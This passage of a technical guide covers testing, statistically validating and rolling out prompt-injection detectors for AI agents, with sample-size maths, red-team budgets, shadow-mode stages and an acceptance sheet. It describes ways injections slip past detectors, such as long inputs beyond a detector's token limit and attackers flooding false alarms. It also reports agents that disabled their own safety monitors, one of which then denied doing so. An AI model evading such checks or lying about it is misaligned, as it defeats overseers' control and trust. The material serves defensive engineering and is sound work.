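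Choosing between detectors inflates the measured detection rate in the same way. Suppose fifteen detectors would each catch 65 percent of attacks in the long run, and their errors are independent. If a developer tries all fifteen on 100 attacks, the highest-scoring one will catch about 73 by luck. The developer therefore has to test the chosen detector again on new attacks.

The third error is to rely on a pooled score that hides a failing category. For example, Sheltron scores 57.2 percent on BIPIA, close to a 60 percent target, but catches only 16 percent of one group of attacks on code. Listing results by category is enough to reveal this.

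The developer should also list the results by the harm each attack would do. CAISI's average of 57 percent gave the same weight to sending a stranger a harmless email and to downloading and running a malicious script. The script attack did more damage and also had a high success rate. An attack that sent out the user's largest files and deleted the originals succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against ignoring it for that reason.

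### Checking long inputs and formatting

Ten of the fifteen detectors that Liu tested process at most 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 English words. Most of the fifteen cut off anything beyond their limit, so an injection near the end of a long email never reaches them. The developer can test for this by placing the same attack at the start, middle and end of outputs several times longer than the limit. If detection drops sharply towards the end, the detector isn't processing the whole text.

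The usual remedy is to split the text into segments and use the highest score, but this gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If each segment has an independent 0.05 percent chance of a false alarm, an output with ten segments has about a 0.5 percent chance. The harmless sample therefore needs long outputs too. The segments should also overlap so that no attack is split across a boundary.

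Formatting needs a similar check, which the developer can do by scoring the same harmless outputs with and without their field labels, markup and source tags. When Liu stripped the markup from software documentation pages, PIGuard's false-positive rate on them fell from 24.6 to 5.6 percent and ProtectAI v2's from 9.8 to 4.2 percent.

The developer should compare settings at the threshold the layer will use, because the setting with the fewest false alarms at the default threshold can catch fewer attacks under a strict false-positive limit. At the default threshold, Sheltron wrongly flagged 10.6 percent of clean AgentDojo outputs with the tag for tool results and 28.6 percent with a generic tag. But when Liu moved the threshold to allow 1 percent false positives, Sheltron caught 20.1 percent of the attacks with the tool-result tag and 30.3 percent with the generic one.

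### How many attacks the test needs

If a detector catches 65 of 100 attacks, the observed rate is 65 percent, but the true rate could be several points higher or lower. A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures it in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. The Wilson interval is a good choice for detection rates because it also works near 0 and 100 percent. For an observed rate *p* in *n* independent attacks, it is

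(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

If a detector catches 65 of 100 test attacks, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate is about 55 to 74 percent. That interval extends beyond both ends of a 60 to 70 percent target, so the test cannot confirm that the rate is in the target range. To get a margin of 5 points either way, the developer needs about 1.96² × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.05², or 350 attacks.

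A test of a minimum rate is harder to pass. The example target for an email agent required the whole interval to be at or above 65 percent for each type of attack. A detector whose true rate is exactly 65 percent would pass only 2 or 3 percent of the time, so the developer needs a detector that is clearly better than the target. The table shows how the chance of passing depends on test size.

| Attacks of one type | Number the detector must catch | Chance of passing if the true rate is 70% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 75% |
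|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 16% | 55% |
| 400 | 279 | 57% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 680 | 92% | nearly 100% |

With 400 attacks of each type, a detector with a true detection rate of 70 percent fails almost as often as it passes. If it has to pass on two types and the results are independent, its chance of passing both is about a third. The developer should either run a larger test from the start or state a lower minimum, rather than relax the rule after a failure.

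### How many harmless items the test needs

False positives are rare, so a sample large enough to estimate the detection rate well may be far too small to estimate the false-positive rate. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* independent items is (1 − *f*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *f* is about 3/*n*. A developer who sees no false positives can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

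Horizon-Labs flagged none of Liu's 339 clean AgentDojo outputs, but that only supports a claim that its false-positive rate is below about 0.9 percent. To support the reviewer's limit of 0.05 percent, the developer needs about 6,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms, which means replaying 1,500 tasks at four outputs per task.

A good detector can easily fail this test by chance. On 6,000 outputs, a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.01 percent has a 45 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm. Testing on more outputs and allowing a few false alarms gives the same confidence in the limit and makes a good detector less likely to fail.

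| False alarms allowed | Harmless outputs needed for a 0.05% limit | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 75% |
| 2 | 12,600 | 87% |
| 3 | 15,500 | 93% |

The developer has to choose a row before the test. Anyone who starts with 6,000 outputs and adds more after each false alarm will eventually pass some detectors whose false-positive rate exceeds the limit.

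### Why items from one task count for less

These sample sizes assume that the items are independent, but false alarms often cluster within a task. When each task has *m* outputs and the correlation between their verdicts is ρ, a sample of *n* outputs contains about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With four outputs per task and a correlation of 0.5, 6,000 outputs are worth 2,400. If the detector flags none, they support a limit of 0.125 percent instead of 0.05 percent. In the extreme case, the outputs in a task always get the same verdict and each task counts as one item. Liu's 339 outputs then amount to 97 tasks, and the bound for a detector with no false alarms rises from 0.9 to about 3 percent.

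Attacks that share a text are not independent either. Liu's main AgentDojo test has 432 injected outputs but only three templates. Treating the outputs as independent gives Prompt Guard 2 a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, yet its detection rate rose by more than 9 points when Liu switched to five other templates. If a developer reaches 350 attacks by placing 35 texts in ten fields each, and results for the same text have a correlation of 0.5, those attacks give about as much information as 64 independent ones. The margin of error then widens from 5 to about 12 points.

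One remedy is to resample whole groups. The developer randomly draws as many tasks as the original test had, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Liu did this for the share of tasks blocked, but resampled individual outputs for the detection rates, so the detection intervals may be too narrow. For detection, the groups should be attack texts or families. The method doesn't work when there are no false alarms, because every round then gives zero. In that case the cautious choice is to apply the rule of three to the number of tasks.

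A statistical model can account for several kinds of grouping at once. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate each test item's difficulty as well as a system's performance. NIST tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that they quantified uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. The report distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own items from accuracy on the wider range of items the benchmark represents. Accuracy on the wider range is usually what matters for an injection detector, because attackers will not limit themselves to the test's 35 texts.

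### Adding a red-team stage with a fixed budget

The tests so far use only static attacks. A detector that catches most of these can miss almost all attacks adapted to evade it, so the developer also needs a stage in which people or automated systems revise their attacks after each failure. The result means little unless readers know how much effort went into the attacks, so the plan has to state the time and number of attempts allowed. A small company might give two testers 40 hours each and allow up to 64 attempts on each of 20 harmful goals. The plan should also state whether the testers see the detector's verdicts or scores and whether they can practise on a copy of it.

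The result is the number of goals achieved, for example 7 of 20 within 64 attempts. It shouldn't be averaged with the static detection rate, which counts attacks instead of goals. If the testers record which attempt achieved each goal, the developer can also report how many goals had been achieved after one attempt and after ten. Which goals the testers achieved matters as much as how many, because one unauthorised payment may be worse than six falsified summaries.

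Even if a small red team achieves none of the 20 goals, the result is weak evidence. The rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 15 percent on the attack success rate, and that bound applies only to similar goals, testers and budgets. More time or a stronger attacking model could change the result. Once the developer uses successful attacks to improve the layer, the next test needs new attacks because the old ones have become tuning data.

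Red-team attacks are meant to make the agent misbehave, so the test has to run in isolation. Under AMTSO's draft, testers should host malicious servers and pages themselves or keep them from affecting anyone else. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published practices for training and evaluating AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include single-use infrastructure, a strict list of permitted network addresses, and a monitored gateway for all traffic. The practices mainly address agents that misbehave without being told to, but the same precautions suit an agent under attack.

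### What testing guidance covers

AMTSO's June draft comes closest to this procedure, but it deals with whole products instead of detectors. A product gets credit for stopping an attack at any point before the harm occurs. A replay test covers only one stage, and the draft says testers should balance replay tests with attacks that run from start to finish. A developer can use replay for the thousands of items that a low false-positive limit requires and run the full agent on a smaller set.

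The draft also has stronger checks for changes in the agent than a replay test does. It suggests checking, before and after the main test, that each attack works without the layer, because a model update or an unreachable server can make an attack harmless between the two checks. Testers should normally reset the agent's memory and files between independent cases. Where the model's behaviour varies, they should repeat the runs and report all outcomes, including those they can't classify. They should also prefer evidence such as tool-call records and network traffic to the vendor's account.

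The AMTSO draft calls for error margins but leaves the tester to choose the number of attacks, the number of repeated runs and an acceptable false-positive rate. It also doesn't explain how to fix a threshold. The version AMTSO adopted in September may differ.

Government guidance concentrates on benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) presents a draft on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, for agents as well as language models. NIST took comments until the end of March and doesn't appear to have published a final version. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-teaming and agent evaluations, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents.

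Some proposed metrics hide the uncertainty in test results. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is an early draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It proposes 55 security metrics, including one for indirect injection. Each is the number of test cases passed divided by the total. A system that passes 65 of 100 cases therefore gets the same score as one that passes 650 of 1,000, although the confidence interval for the first is about three times as wide.

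### An example of a release gate

One open-source developer uses confidence intervals to decide whether a new version of a firewall for language models is ready. The developer posted the rule and several results in a forum thread, *A Bidirectional LLM Firewall*, starting in December 2025. The test uses 3,072 harmless texts, split evenly into eight categories of 384, and 912 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection. A version passes if the upper end of the 95 percent Wilson interval is below 5 percent for false positives in every category and below 10 percent for missed harmful requests.

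This rule is better than a pooled average, in which seven good categories can offset a bad one. A category with too few texts also fails, even if the firewall flags none of them. But 5 percent is a loose limit. A category could have ten false alarms in 384 texts, or 2.6 percent, and still pass. In the example service, that rate would mean about 2,600 false alarms a day. To support a limit of 0.05 percent in each of eight categories, the developer would need about 48,000 harmless texts.

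In the first posted run, the firewall blocked all 912 harmful requests and none of the harmless texts. The upper end of the confidence interval for the false-positive rate was 0.12 percent overall and 0.99 percent in each category. A later run on test sets of the same size had 11 false positives, with an interval of 0.20 to 0.64 percent. The two overall intervals don't overlap, so the difference probably came from a change in the firewall or its configuration rather than from chance in the selection of texts. A confidence interval doesn't account for such changes. Another forum user advised the developer to record the exact configuration of every run and compare those records first.

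The developer had also found that one testing tool could implicitly label requests as attacks, which changed how the firewall handled them and gave it part of the answer it was being tested on. The developer changed the tool so that tests could use the normal production setting.

The test's harmful requests concern matters such as copyright, cybercrime and misinformation, so the 100 percent score also doesn't measure how well the firewall detects injections in tool outputs. The developer apparently ran the same test several times while changing the firewall, which makes the texts part of the tuning data. The other forum user described the perfect run as no observed failures in a finite sample, and recommended adding multi-turn attacks, instructions hidden in tool outputs and harmless text from real businesses. Until the developer adds these, the firewall could pass its own gate and still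 miss most of the injections an agent encounters.

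## Moving from shadow mode to enforcement

A layer can pass a good validation test and still cause trouble in live use because of slow servers, impatient users and messages the test didn't cover. It is safer to start in shadow mode and let the layer block more as evidence accumulates.

The Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand recommend a similar approach for agents themselves in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to widen an agent's access and autonomy in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand and when to roll back. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out using them on many mailboxes.

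### Four stages

The agencies give no numeric conditions for moving between phases. The table lists suggested conditions for the example service, which screens 100,000 tool outputs a day and has a reviewer with time for 50 alarms. The limits on alarms and blocked tasks are based on the reviewer's available time, and the other figures are judgements.

| Stage | What the layer does | Conditions to start | Conditions to move on |
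|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Records verdicts without acting on them | The detector did well in replay tests, and access controls protect the logs, which contain private messages | One week to set the threshold, then two weeks averaging no more than 50 alarms a day; the detector passes its detection tests at that threshold |
| Warnings | Passes flagged outputs to the agent and warns the user | The reviewer can check every alarm on the same day | Volunteers stop the task in at least 80 of 100 planted attacks |
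| Limited blocking | Withholds flagged outputs for 5 percent of users; for everyone else, holds high-risk actions in tasks with a flagged output | Staff have practised stopping the agent, and users can ask for a withheld item | Four weeks with no more than 0.2 percent of tasks wrongly blocked |
| General enforcement | Withholds flagged outputs for everyone | The developer can return to an earlier stage within minutes | None; monitoring continues |

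A detector in shadow mode doesn't block injections. If ten injections a day reach the agent and it obeys 4 percent of them, about 2.8 succeed each week. Blocking at a 65 percent detection rate would prevent about 1.8 of those for each week that enforcement starts sooner. Teams can enforce fixed rules on the most harmful actions, such as requiring approval for payments to new recipients, while the detector is still in shadow mode. OpenAI advises in its enterprise guide against relying only on advisory checks, such as a reviewing model's opinion, to prevent effects that must never happen automatically.

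Blocking for a random 5 percent of users lets the developer compare those users' task success rate with everyone else's. Over four weeks, they would run about 35,000 tasks. If 95 percent of tasks normally succeed, the comparison would almost certainly reveal a drop of half a percentage point. It would probably miss a drop of 0.2 points, so the reviewer still has to count wrongly blocked tasks directly. The other 95 percent of users have less protection during the comparison, so the table adds a hold on high-risk actions for them.

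Before granting an agent broad autonomy, OpenAI recommends drills that include a compromised capability and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. Staff should practise stopping a task and revoking its credentials as separate steps, because a stopped task's access tokens may still be valid, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

### What live traffic can measure

Live traffic is very good for measuring false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent, one day yields about 50 false alarms. The 95 percent interval for that count is about 37 to 66, or a rate of 0.037 to 0.066 percent. Two weeks yield about 700 false alarms and narrow the range to about 0.046 to 0.054 percent.

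The reviewer has to read the alarms to know how many are false. The few injections the detector misses hardly affect the calculation, because they make up a tiny share of the outputs the developer counts as harmless. Clustering matters more, because if alarms come in groups of four from the same task, 50 alarms in a day give only as much information as 12 or 13 independent ones. Two weeks in shadow mode may also miss rare events such as the end of a financial quarter.

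Shadow mode can also measure how long each check takes, how many outputs the detector fails to scan, and whether a few users receive most of the alarms. It can't measure what happens after a block. If the detector blocks an email, the agent may fetch it again and raise a second alarm, or may finish the task without it. AMTSO therefore suggests running the same workflows in three configurations, with the product disabled, monitoring only, and blocking.

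The developer can learn almost nothing about the detection rate from live traffic without finding out which injections the layer missed. If the reviewer confirms six injections among one day's alarms, the layer may have caught six of seven or six of sixty.

### Planted attacks and samples of unflagged items

Developers can measure the detection rate of a defence layer in shadow mode by planting attacks in the live system and counting how many the layer flags. Because shadow mode doesn't block attacks, the agent still reads them and may obey them. The attacks therefore belong in test accounts that contain invented data and fake secrets, with any outgoing messages routed to servers the developer controls.

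Some of the planted items should be exact copies of outputs that the detector flagged in the replay test. If one of these gets through, something is wrong with the live setup. The layer may be cutting off long texts, using the wrong source tag or not running at all. Planting twenty a day would reveal most of these faults quickly.

The developer still needs new attacks to estimate the detection rate. Planting 25 a day for two weeks would provide the 350 needed for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. These attacks should come from families that the developer didn't use for tuning, and the developer should exclude all planted items from the count of live alarms.

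Planted attacks include only what the testers thought of, so checking some of the items that the detector passed is also worthwhile. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system that monitors OpenAI's own models for misbehaviour. For most activity, OpenAI sends a random 5 percent of what passes the first screening for further review.

In the example service, 5 percent is 5,000 outputs a day, far too many for a person to read. A second model would have to read them first, and if it wrongly flagged 1 percent, those 50 outputs would fill the reviewer's day. With 65 percent detection, the layer misses 3.5 injections a day, so the sample would contain about one every six days, or about ten in 60 days. Even if the second model found all ten, the developer could only narrow the detection rate to between about 50 and 80 percent. That range is too wide to confirm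 a target, but even one missed injection found in the sample can reveal an attack family that nobody had tested.

### When the detector fails to answer

When a detector times out or crashes, the layer has to handle the output without a verdict. Claw-Stack's *Governance & Security* (2026) documents a security plugin for OpenClaw agents that fails open. If the plugin's code is missing, crashes or takes too long, the agent's call goes ahead and the plugin logs a warning. Its developers argue that a broken layer that blocks legitimate work is worse than a temporarily absent one.

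Suppose the detector times out on 2 percent of outputs and the layer fails open. If the timeouts are random, the layer's effective detection rate falls only from 65 to 63.7 percent. But if very long messages cause the timeouts, an attacker can bypass the detector by sending them.

Failing closed (withholding every unscanned output) removes that opening, but it would also withhold 2,000 outputs a day, 40 times the service's limit for false alarms. Timeouts on that scale are plausible with a slow judge, such as the locally run model in Li's test of PRISM.

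The Five Eyes agencies recommend that agents stop and ask a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain, but they also recommend keeping part of the system working when something fails. A developer can do both by letting the agent continue with low-risk steps and holding payments, outgoing messages and deletions until the scan finishes.

### Exceptions and detectors that someone switches off

Users who keep hitting false alarms will ask for exceptions, such as trusting everything from one supplier. No public study appears to measure how much these exceptions reduce detection, but the loss can be much larger than the share of traffic they cover. For example, if a defence detects 65 percent of injections, and exceptions cover 10 percent of outputs that carry 30 percent of the injections, overall detection falls to 45.5 percent.

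OpenAI's guide recommends telling operators which control blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. It also recommends granting authority temporarily rather than permanently. Each exception to a detector should likewise expire after a set time, and it should cover only one named tool or source. The detector should keep scoring exempt items so the developer can see what it would have flagged.

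There also appears to be no documented case of a team switching off an injection detector because of false alarms. The risk is still credible, because many Claude Code users have bypassed permission prompts. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards tools with less oversight.

Agents can disable monitoring too. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports two incidents during internal coding work in October. One agent, told not to send workplace chat messages, switched off alerts meant for the security team. Another removed its own monitor while copying code and then denied doing so. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. The reported incidents show why an agent shouldn't have permission to change the layer that checks it, although false alarms played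 no part in them.

A long gap between alarms can show that a detector has stopped working. If a detector normally raises 50 alarms a day, independently and at a constant average rate, fewer than one in 100,000 six-hour periods would pass without an alarm by chance. Planted attacks with known correct verdicts would reveal the failure sooner.

### What Operator's monitor shows about updates

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a monitor for Operator, an agent that used websites by looking at screenshots and controlling a mouse and keyboard. The monitor paused the agent when it suspected an injection on the screen. It detected 76 of 77 injection attempts from red-team sessions (99 percent). After testers discovered new attacks in one session, OpenAI updated the monitor and raised its detection rate from 79 to 99 percent in a day.

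The quick repair is encouraging, but the updated monitor's 99 percent is probably a poor predictor of how well it will catch the next new attack. OpenAI does not report testing the update on attacks it hadn't used to develop the update. The 79 percent may also overstate how well the old monitor handled the new attacks. If the new attacks made up a fifth of the test and the old monitor still caught 99 percent of the rest, it caught almost none of the new ones.

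The monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. This false-positive rate of 0.34 percent is about seven times the example service's limit. OpenAI also reports 90 percent precision, but precision would be about 3 percent if one screen in 10,000 carried an injection.

OpenAI first released Operator to a small group to watch real use closely. Within weeks, Willison described how a researcher had got the agent to leak a private email address from a site where the user was logged in.

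OpenAI (2025) repeated one of its prompt-injection tests when it replaced Operator's model in May. The new model was susceptible to 20 percent of the scenarios, compared with 23 percent for the old one. The original test had only 31 scenarios, so the difference is about one scenario. The monitor stayed the same, and OpenAI published no new detection rate for it.

OpenAI now reports attack success rates for its models. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 percent of the time, and indirect injections 3.77 percent. These rates can't be compared with the monitor's 99 percent detection rate. No newer detection rate for an OpenAI injection monitor appears to be public.

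### When to measure again

A test result applies to one combination of agent, detector and traffic. AMTSO's draft warns that results may not carry over to another model or even another release, and that the same model can behave differently in another host program. The Five Eyes agencies recommend evaluating agents under changes in tools, models and access, and regularly testing whether the agents can get past their safeguards.

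| Change | What can shift | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model in the agent | How often it obeys missed attacks, and which outputs it reads | Attacks with the layer off, the red-team stage, and a week of alarm counts |
| New or updated tool | The format of harmless outputs, and the places where an outsider can put text | Harmless outputs from that tool, and attacks in every new field |
| New language | Both detection and false alarms | Separate harmless samples and attacks in that language |
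| New detector version, prompt or threshold | Everything | The full test, then shadow mode alongside the old version |
| New attack family | Detection of that family | New examples before and after the update, and the harmless sample |

Tool updates are easy to overlook. In OpenAI's example, an update gives a read-only connector an action that can change data. OpenAI recommends blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it. A detector hosted by a third party can also change without notice, but the daily planted attacks may reveal the change.

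The harmless sample belongs in the last row because an update that catches a new attack can also flag more ordinary text. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) describes a typical trigger for such a re-test. After internal tests found a new class of attack on its Atlas browser, OpenAI released a newly trained model and stronger safeguards.

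If the test changes, the developer has to run the old system on the new test before comparing scores. OpenAI (2026) did this for GPT-6 Astra in September, publishing the model's results on updated alignment evaluations after the original release.

### A filled-in acceptance sheet

For the example service, the developer fixes the threshold in the first week of shadow mode and then scores the test attacks at that threshold.

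| What the layer has to catch | Target | Test | Judgement or calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text that openly overrides instructions | At least 65% | 400 working attacks, at least 279 flagged | 65% and 400 are judgement; 279 is calculated |
| Injected text that reads like an ordinary request | None yet | 400 working attacks, to measure a baseline | Judgement |
| Agent opens a listed secrets file | At least 95% | 60 attempts, some through scripts, all flagged | 95% is judgement; 60 is calculated |
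| Exact copy of a stored secret in outgoing text | 100% | 300 copies across every route the filter covers, none missed | 100% and 300 are judgement; no misses would support a rate of 99% |
| Key in a known format in outgoing text | At least 90% for each format | 300 generated keys per format, at least 281 flagged | 90% and 300 are judgement; 281 is calculated |
| Page or message that asks for a password | None yet | 100 requests, to measure a baseline | Judgement |
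| Skill written to steal keys | No unapproved skill can be installed | 30 attempts, all refused | Judgement; no failures would support a refusal rate of 90% |

Until the developer has a baseline for the two rows without a target, it is safest to assume that the detector catches none of the attacks in those rows. The agent should therefore log in through a password manager without seeing the passwords, and a person should approve messages to new recipients. The last row relies on a list of approved skills because the best skill scanner flagged nearly a quarter of harmless skills. OpenAI likewise prefers skills the organisation owns to unreviewed downloads.

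| Limit or budget | Value | Judgement or calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms from all checks together | At most 50 a day on average, over two weeks | Calculated from a judgement: four hours of review at five minutes each |
| False-positive rate on tool outputs | At most 0.05% | Calculated: 50 / 100,000 |
| Clean replayed outputs for testing each new version | 15,500, at most 3 flagged | Calculated, assuming independent outputs |
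| Wrongly blocked tasks | At most 0.2% | Calculated from four outputs per task |
| Outputs the detector fails to scan | At most 0.1% | Judgement |
| Planted attacks after launch | 20 a day with known verdicts and 100 new overt ones a month | Judgement |
| Red-team budget | Two testers for 40 hours each, plus an automated attacker; 20 goals, up to 64 attempts on each | Judgement |
| Red-team result | No success on the 12 goals that send data, move money or delete something; successes on the other 8 reported | Judgement; zero of 12 still allows a true success rate of up to 22% |

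The budget includes an automated attacker because human testers alone can miss many successful attacks. OpenAI found that its automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84 percent of indirect injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13 percent for human testers.

Too many false alarms or a successful attack should stop or reverse the rollout, but false alarms are a reason to loosen the layer, while a successful attack is a reason to restrict the agent. An attacker could therefore cause false alarms until the developer turns blocking off. The reviewer should check where the alarms come from before anyone loosens the layer, and the limits on high-risk actions should stay in force throughout.

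| Result | Response | Judgement or calculation |
|---|---|---|
| An injection makes the agent send out private data, pay someone or delete something | Disable that action for all users, revoke the credentials behind it, and test again before restoring it | Judgement |
| The layer flags 55 or fewer of the month's 100 new overt attacks | Require approval for every high-risk action until the detector passes a new test | Calculated: the 95 percent interval is then entirely below 65% |
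| A planted attack with a known verdict passes | Hold high-risk actions until an engineer finds the cause | Judgement |
| Alarms average more than 50 a day for a week | Return to warnings for the internal tools that cause them; hold messages from any outside sender that causes them | The limit is calculated; one week is judgement |
| The detector fails to scan more than 0.1% of outputs in a day | Stop adding users, and hold high-risk actions in the affected tasks | Judgement |
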